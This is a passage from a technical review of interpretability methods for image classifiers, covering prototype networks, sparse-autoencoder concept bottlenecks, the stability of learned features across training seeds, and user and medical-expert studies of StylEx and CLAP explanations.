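*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) addresses sensitivity to tiny changes in an image. Suppose a classifier picks the class of the nearest prototype, and an image's features lie at distance 1 from a prototype of the right class and 3 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the features by less than 1 changes each distance by less than 1, so the prediction stays the same. If the network magnifies changes by at most a factor of L, no pixel change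 smaller than 1/L can alter the prediction. Khan and colleagues encourage such a limit during training but check it only on samples, so they measure robustness without proving it. Even a proven limit would not ensure that the network measures similarity the way a person judges it.

### The prototypes in an ordinary classifier

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that many ordinary classifiers are already prototype networks in a formal sense. The proof applies to convolutional networks, such as ResNet and DenseNet, that average their final grid of features and pass the result to a linear layer. It does not cover older designs such as VGG, which end in several fully connected layers.

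Let h_r be the features at position r, R the number of positions and c_j the final layer's weights for class j. Leaving out the constant, the class score is

(1/R Σ_r h_r) · c_j = 1/R Σ_r (h_r · c_j).

The left side averages the features and then applies the weights, while the right side compares each position with c_j and then averages the results. For example, with features (4, 0) and (0, 2) at two positions and weights (1, 0.5), the average is (2, 1) and the score is 2.5. Comparing each position separately gives 4 and 1, which also average 2.5. The weights for a class can therefore be treated as its prototype, with h_r · c_j measuring similarity. The same algebra makes Grad-CAM exact for the last step of these networks.

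These prototypes describe the data poorly. On CUB, the cosine between a class's weights and the features of its images averaged 0.51, an angle of about 60 degrees. The weights show which side of a boundary a species lies on, but not what its members look like. Each class also has only one prototype, which cannot represent both a colourful male and a brown female.

Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore keep the trained network but replace its final layer. They use k-means clustering to find several typical feature lists for each class, and the new classifier picks the class of the nearest one. Accuracy on CUB fell only from 79.1% to 78.6%, and with a single prototype per class the average cosine rose to 0.93. The ProtoPNet they trained for comparison reached 66.4%, but Chen and colleagues had reported 79.2% with the same base network on cropped photographs, so this gap may be weak evidence about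 prototype networks in general.

If almost any modern convolutional classifier computes its label by comparison with prototypes, that property cannot be what makes a model inherently interpretable. Interpretability depends on whether people can understand the prototypes, and this needs testing for ProtoPNet as much as for ResNet. In the k-means version, a separate procedure finds the prototypes after training, as in a post-hoc method, but the new classifier uses them to predict, as in an inherently interpretable model.

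### From sparse autoencoder to concept bottleneck

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lead to a similar mixture. An SAE takes a list of activations x from a trained vision model and rewrites it as

x̂ = Wa + b.

The columns of W are the dictionary, which contains more directions than x has numbers. An encoder, usually a single linear layer followed by a step that removes negative values, computes the coefficients a. Training minimises

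½|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_j a_j,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large coefficients. For the embedding (2, 2) in the earlier example, the coefficients sum to 4 if the autoencoder uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only to 2.83 if it uses the diagonal direction alone, with every direction scaled to length 1. The penalty therefore favours the single feature. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients.

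DN-CBM, one of the models in CBM-Bench, uses a sparse autoencoder to turn the 768 numbers that CLIP computes for an image into 6,144 features, which it names afterwards. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the features' coefficients, so the features replace the labelled concepts of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

The features are a post-hoc explanation of CLIP, because a separate procedure found them after CLIP was trained. The new classifier is inherently interpretable, because it computes its score only from these features. Its weights therefore accurately show how the features affect the label, even if the features' names are wrong. But the weights describe only the new classifier, so explaining an existing classifier built on the same activations would still require showing that it uses the same features.

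Models described as sparse can also use many features per image. Alshami and colleagues count an average of 615 active features per CUB image in DN-CBM, 256 in a model called MSAE and 95 in one called CFM. A doctor could not read 615 contributions to a diagnosis. But removing a few of the most influential features sharply reduced the accuracy of most models in the benchmark, which suggests that a short list would capture much of what matters. CFM's accuracy fell more slowly on two of the three datasets.

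### Whether a feature has one visual meaning

CBM-Bench compares these three SAE models with two others that need no concept labels. SALF-CBM uses CLIP to relate image regions to concepts, and D-CBM clusters image segments. MSAE and CFM use "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from coarse to fine.

The benchmark's coherence score measures whether a feature responds to similar things in different images. A heatmap locates the evidence for the feature in each image, and DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, converts the highlighted region into a vector. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. All five models had low coherence, and their scores were even lower on the two datasets of small object parts than on CUB.

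Alshami and colleagues introduce the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS) to find features with several meanings. They take the 15 images that activate a feature most strongly and sort their DINOv2 descriptions into two to six clusters. A silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how clearly the clusters separate. A feature counts as polysemantic if its best score reaches a chosen threshold. The following results use a threshold of 0.10 and 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

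| Model | Polysemantic features (VPS) | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.35 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.16 |

An older measure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE), gives different results. A vision-language model describes each highlighted region in a few words, and CPE is high when the descriptions spread over many meanings. By this measure, all five models are highly polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE are among the worst.

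The two measures disagree partly because similar-looking regions can get different descriptions. A feature for yellow stripes might produce "wasp", "feather" and "road marking", which CPE counts as three meanings although the pattern is the same. Conversely, the word "wing" can describe parts of a bird and an aeroplane that look different. CPE also cuts out each region at a fixed heatmap threshold, so a poor cut can produce a misleading description.

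Alshami and colleagues prefer VPS and support it with the judgements of 45 people on 60 features. These judgements correlated at 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. The reported p-values are 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, which is odd because the larger correlation over the same 60 features should have the smaller p-value. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the difference between the correlations to be significant.

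VPS detects a feature whose examples fall into separate groups, such as cat faces and car fronts. But if all 15 examples are unrelated, they form no clear groups, and the feature counts as having one meaning. This may make D-CBM look better than it is, since it has the second-best VPS in the table but low coherence. A low VPS is therefore good evidence that a feature has one meaning only when coherence is high.

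The benchmark also includes a dictionary disentanglement score, which is 1 minus the average cosine between dictionary directions, with negative cosines counted as zero. All three SAE models score close to 1, but this does not show that their features are visually distinct, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and would score about 0.99.

### Whether retraining finds the same features

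A feature that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained with another random seed may be an accident of training. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the seed. Agreement between the resulting dictionaries of feature directions was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper proposed building each direction as a mixture of typical data points and reported much better agreement with this method.

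*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this improvement to the starting point. All runs of the archetypal method began with the same dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting points on a small language model, the archetypal dictionaries ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. They also found that cosine similarity exaggerates agreement on DINOv2 unless one first subtracts the average activation, because all directions otherwise share a component.

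Further evidence also comes from language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) improved agreement between training runs with different random seeds by linking each feature's encoder weights to its dictionary direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large group of features reappeared across seeds and a smaller group did not. The share that reappeared was far smaller for a network with random weights. Features that did not reappear could still receive plausible descriptions, so a plausible description does not show that a feature will reappear after retraining.

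Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied vision and language models in *Beyond SAEs*. They first created artificial activations of 768 numbers from known directions, about 60 of which were active at a time. The table shows how closely the learned dictionaries matched the true one when all features were equally common.

| True features | Standard autoencoder | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
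| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Success therefore depends on how many features the vision model contains, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Part of the problem is that the encoder estimates all coefficients in a single step. Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for each image before updating the dictionary. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others. On real vision and language models, it improved the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six kinds of SAE.

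In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed across seeds also tended to be closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports retraining with different seeds as a check, but the data had exactly the sparse structure that the methods assume. On real images, an autoencoder could mix heart size and lung shape in the same way every time it is retrained.

Squires and Ravikumar's theorem shows that sparse data can determine the true directions, but not that training will find them. Choi and colleagues cite an older guarantee for methods that, like ConSDL, alternate between estimating coefficients and updating the dictionary. These methods can recover the true coefficients and dictionary if they have enough data and start with a dictionary close to the true one. No one can check how close the starting dictionary is on a real vision model, because that would require knowing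 the true features in advance. No comparable theorem seems to exist for the usual SAE with a learned encoder.

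## Judgements by lay users and medical experts

User studies measure how well people make sense of the features that either kind of method finds. Lay users recognised many features easily but were poor at using explanations to catch a classifier's mistakes. Medical experts recognised known signs of disease in generated images, but also found artefacts of how hospitals had collected the data.

### What users can and cannot judge

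Researchers can test whether people recognise a feature by asking them to match or name it. They can also test whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output or notice when that output is wrong. In *Clarity* (2026), for example, participants judged whether a concept bottleneck model was correct from its concepts alone, which were coloured green if they supported the prediction and red if they opposed it. These tasks have right answers, so researchers can score the participants.

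Users cannot tell whether an explanation matches the classifier's computation, because they never see it, but researchers sometimes ask them to judge this. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers to rate whether the explanation had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. If a classifier recognised ducks by the water around them, volunteers would probably find "flat bill" more convincing than "water", although only "water" would be true. The study also used only images that the models had classified correctly, so it could not show whether the explanations would expose a mistake.

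### Matching and naming StylEx attributes

*Explaining in Style* includes a two-part user study of the style coordinates that StylEx finds by changing images and measuring the effect on a classifier. In the first part, users saw four short animations of an image changing. The two on the left showed the same coordinate, and users had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would succeed half the time. The study used the top six coordinates each from StylEx and the earlier StyleSpace method of Wu and colleagues.

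| Classifier | Correct answers: Wu and colleagues' method | Correct answers: StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 92% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93% |

On leaf images, users recognised the coordinates from both methods equally well, but changing up to ten coordinates flipped 91% of the classifier's predictions with StylEx and only 15% with the earlier method. People can therefore reliably recognise a feature that hardly affects the classifier's predictions.

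In the second part, other users watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. This part covered only faces, cats and dogs, which lay users know well enough to describe in similar words. For one coordinate of the age classifier, every user wrote "glasses". All but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the earlier method.

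Neither task tests whether a coordinate changes only one property. If a coordinate always enlarged a cat's pupils and darkened its fur, users could match it easily because both changes would appear every time. When asked for the most prominent change, they might all write "pupils" and leave out the fur. The study therefore only partly supports the tick that Taeb and colleagues give StyleGANs for visually distinct features. It shows that each coordinate has a consistent effect and that users can tell the coordinates apart.

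### Heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, with three inherently interpretable models. Two of them, BagNet and ProtoPNet, also appear in the FunnyBirds comparison. The third, ProtoTree, arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the image contains a prototype and follows the matching branch, until it reaches a class. The researchers ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

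In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. The table shows how often participants believed the predictions for CUB photographs.

| Method | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 5 points |
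| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 20 points |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. The participants may have trusted the computer from the start. But the small differences in the last column show that the explanations did little to correct misplaced trust.

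In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct class. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also said which class they thought the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question about a CUB photograph | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, when the model was right | 71% | 46% | 55% | 34% |
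| Correct class, when the model was wrong | 26% | 32% | – | – |
| Model's choice, when the model was right | 69% | 50% | – | – |
| Model's choice, when the model was wrong | 54% | 30% | – | – |

BagNet makes a heatmap for each class, adds up its values and chooses the class with the highest total. The heatmaps therefore show exactly how it decided, and participants who saw four of them could in principle identify the model's choice by finding the strongest. They identified it only half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked so similar. They did better with Grad-CAM, although it is a post-hoc method.

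Grad-CAM also did little to help participants catch errors. When the classifier was wrong, participants identified the class it had chosen 54% of the time but the correct class only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

Participants found the correct class less often on everyday photographs from ImageNet. When the model was right, they identified the correct class 51% of the time with Grad-CAM and 38% with BagNet. Telling them the name of the correct class lowered these figures slightly, to 49% and 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who know the name may prefer the heatmap that best covers the object, even if it is for a wrong class. They also found almost no relationship between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how much participants trusted the prediction. Localisation scores, a common way to evaluate heatmaps, therefore poorly predict how people will use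 them.

#### Simplified prototypes

The results for the prototype networks come from simplified explanations. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, and the ProtoTree model has 511 decision nodes. After pilot studies, the researchers hid ProtoPNet's scores and weights and had participants make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree.

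*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how such models work. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Both are fair criticisms of the comparison between methods, but the full explanations are still hard to use, since pilot participants had found the complete ProtoTree overwhelming.

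Participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly. They had more trouble with the prototypes, and their ratings of how similar a prototype was to the matching part of the image had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative but too uncertain to interpret. Users cannot follow a model's reasoning if they see no resemblance where it calculates a strong one. The bird classifier that kept its accuracy with pictures of cars as prototypes is an extreme case of this problem.

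Participants still wanted explanations, although these had barely helped them to find mistakes. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Their confidence in their understanding fell slightly once they saw their scores.

### More recent user studies

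More recent studies rarely compare the two approaches on the same task. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes close. It asks users to find spurious concepts, such as snow in the background of wolf photographs, in the prototype network PIP-Net and in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which combines the two approaches.

For PIP-Net, users look at ten image patches for each prototype and mark the prototypes that focus on the wrong object. For the post-hoc model, they read the names of the concepts it relies on and mark the irrelevant ones. The researchers had deliberately added some possibly spurious names to the concept bank. Spotting the word "snow" is easier than working out what ten patches have in common, so this design cannot separate the effect of the approach from that of using words.

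Other researchers have tested prototypes as post-hoc explanations of ordinary classifiers. *EPIC* (2025) surveyed paid crowd workers, excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question, and continued until it had 60 valid responses for each dataset. In *ProDG* (2026), users saw an image with two sets of generated prototypes, one for the classes the network had activated most strongly and one for random classes. On ImageNet, they chose the better match significantly more often than chance. But this test is easy because a generated dog resembles a photograph of a dog more than a generated lorry does, whatever the network computed. The distinction task in *HIVE* is harder because its explanations are mostly for classes the model ranked highly.

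### CLAP on chest X-rays

Lay users can judge whether a picture shows a beak, but interpreting an X-ray requires medical training, and nobody knows all the factors that produced the image. Taeb and colleagues trained CLAP on a public collection of chest X-rays with 14 yes-or-no labels, 13 for diseases and one for whether the patient was healthy. CLAP's accuracy was 0.903, compared with 0.898 for the characteristic-capturing VAE (CCVAE).

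These accuracies are less impressive than they look if most of the diseases are rare. A classifier that never diagnosed a disease present in one patient in ten would still be right about that disease in 90% of patients.

The learned features included heart shape, lung shape and what the researchers called pulmonary thickening. CLAP gave lung shape and thickening more relative weight for infiltration, in which dense material builds up in the lungs, than for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Taeb and colleagues consider this natural, but a collapsed lung also changes shape, so giving lung shape more weight for atelectasis would have seemed just as natural.

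The researchers named the features from latent traversals, and they thank one person for help interpreting the X-rays. They did not run a study with doctors.

Another limitation is the image size of only 64 by 64 pixels. If an X-ray covers 35 centimetres of the body, each pixel represents about half a centimetre. The outline of the heart is visible at this resolution, but many smaller signs of disease are not.

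### StylEx attributes before expert panels

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) carried out a more systematic study in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays, using images 512 pixels wide, and showed the resulting attributes to panels of experts. The X-ray panel had a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers and four researchers from fields such as epidemiology and human–computer interaction. The eye panel had two ophthalmologists in place of the radiologist.

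The clinicians first noted what changed in each set of animations. The social and socio-technical scientists, who could see these notes, then reviewed the attributes. Finally, the whole panel discussed possible reasons for the classifier's response.

| Classifier's prediction | Change that makes it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign of heart disease or high blood pressure |
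| Cataract | Spokes extending into the lens | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly a result of X-raying sicker patients in bed with portable machines |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably reflects the patient's sex |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |

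The known signs are a useful check on the method because StylEx found them without labels for hearts or arteries. If the panel is right about the darker X-rays, they are a real example of the problem noted for CLAP, in which scanner type becomes a core feature.

The evidence about the eyeliner went beyond the panel's opinion. The researchers had trained the same classifier to predict sex, and thickening the eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is more common in women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier might be using make-up as a clue to sex.

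The eyelid result is much less certain because it came from the weakest of the eight classifiers, which had an AUC of 0.70, below the researchers' target of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The panels discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes that had passed the automatic filter. One expert in each field had selected these in advance, partly because the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. The panels' success is therefore weak evidence of what share of StylEx's attributes a doctor would recognise. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that experts could not describe or explain some of the changes. Several panel members were also co-authors of the paper and employees or paid consultants of Google, so their judgements were not independent. The paper presents the panels' interpretations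 as hypotheses, not as evidence of causes, and does not recommend using the method to explain individual diagnoses in a clinic.

### The same leaves in CLAP and StylEx

CLAP and StylEx have both been applied to PlantVillage, a collection of photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, but they answered different questions.

| | CLAP | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Nine tomato diseases, and healthy or not | Healthy or sick |
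| Accuracy of the classifier | 97.2% | At least 95% |
| Main features | Dark spots, leaf colour and leaf shape | Changes that match known signs of disease |
| Evidence that they affect the prediction | Weights in CLAP's own classifier | 91% of predictions flipped with up to ten changes |
| Who judged the features | The researchers | The researchers, and users who matched 92% correctly |

CLAP shows which features distinguish one disease from another. It gave dark spots more weight for bacterial spot, and colour and shape more weight for yellow leaf curl. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding because the disease names already describe these symptoms. CCVAE was slightly more accurate than CLAP, at 97.9%, but its traversals changed several visible features at once.

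StylEx provides no such comparison between diseases, since its classifier only separated healthy leaves from sick ones. Its evidence is stronger in another way, because the researchers changed the images and measured how an independently trained classifier responded, and people outside the project tried to recognise the changes. The true factors behind the photographs are unknown, and neither experiment shows that the features are those factors.

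### Why a recognised feature may not be the true factor

Experts can often find a plausible explanation for whatever they see. Lang and colleagues give an example involving the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before learning how the ring's thickness affected the classifier's prediction, the medical experts reasoned that a thicker ring would indicate an older patient and therefore worse blood sugar control. A thicker ring actually made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar.

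The panel then proposed that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. But if the classifier had responded in the expected direction, the panel might have accepted the first explanation without checking the data.

A traversal can also look perfect when the learned variable is wrong. Suppose that heart size h and lung shape l are independent, each with variance 1, and that a model learns

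u = h + 0.5l and v = l.

To draw an image, the decoder has to recover h = u − 0.5v and l = v. If u changes while v stays fixed, only the heart changes, so a radiologist would name u "heart size". But the value of u that the encoder measures in a patient also depends on the lungs, which the traversal doesn't show because it only displays what the decoder draws when u changes. A patient with an average heart (h = 0) and unusual lungs (l = 2) has u = 1, and the classifier would treat this patient as having an enlarged heart.

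The traversal of v would reveal the problem, because it changes both organs. CLAP's training also discourages this mixture, since u and v are correlated. But a doctor who sees only the first traversal cannot tell whether training has succeeded.

CLAP's results on the synthetic MPI3D images suggest that traversals can look clear even when variables mix factors. Each predictive variable appeared to change one factor, but one version of the paper by Taeb and colleagues gives CLAP a DCI disentanglement score of only 0.47. That is better than the 0.35 for an unsupervised VAE and the 0.02 for CCVAE. But if the score covers all seven factors, a variable that contributed equally to three of them would get 0.44. Some of the mixing may be in the style variables, which CLAP does not try to separate.

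An expert's failure to name a feature does not prove that it is meaningless, because it may be a true factor that no doctor has learned to recognise.

A better test is to measure the named property directly on real images. Radiologists could measure the hearts and lungs in several hundred X-rays and compare the results with the model's values. They would need to check both organs because, in the example, u's correlation of 0.89 with heart size looks like a success, and only its correlation of 0.45 with lung shape would show that u mixes the two properties.
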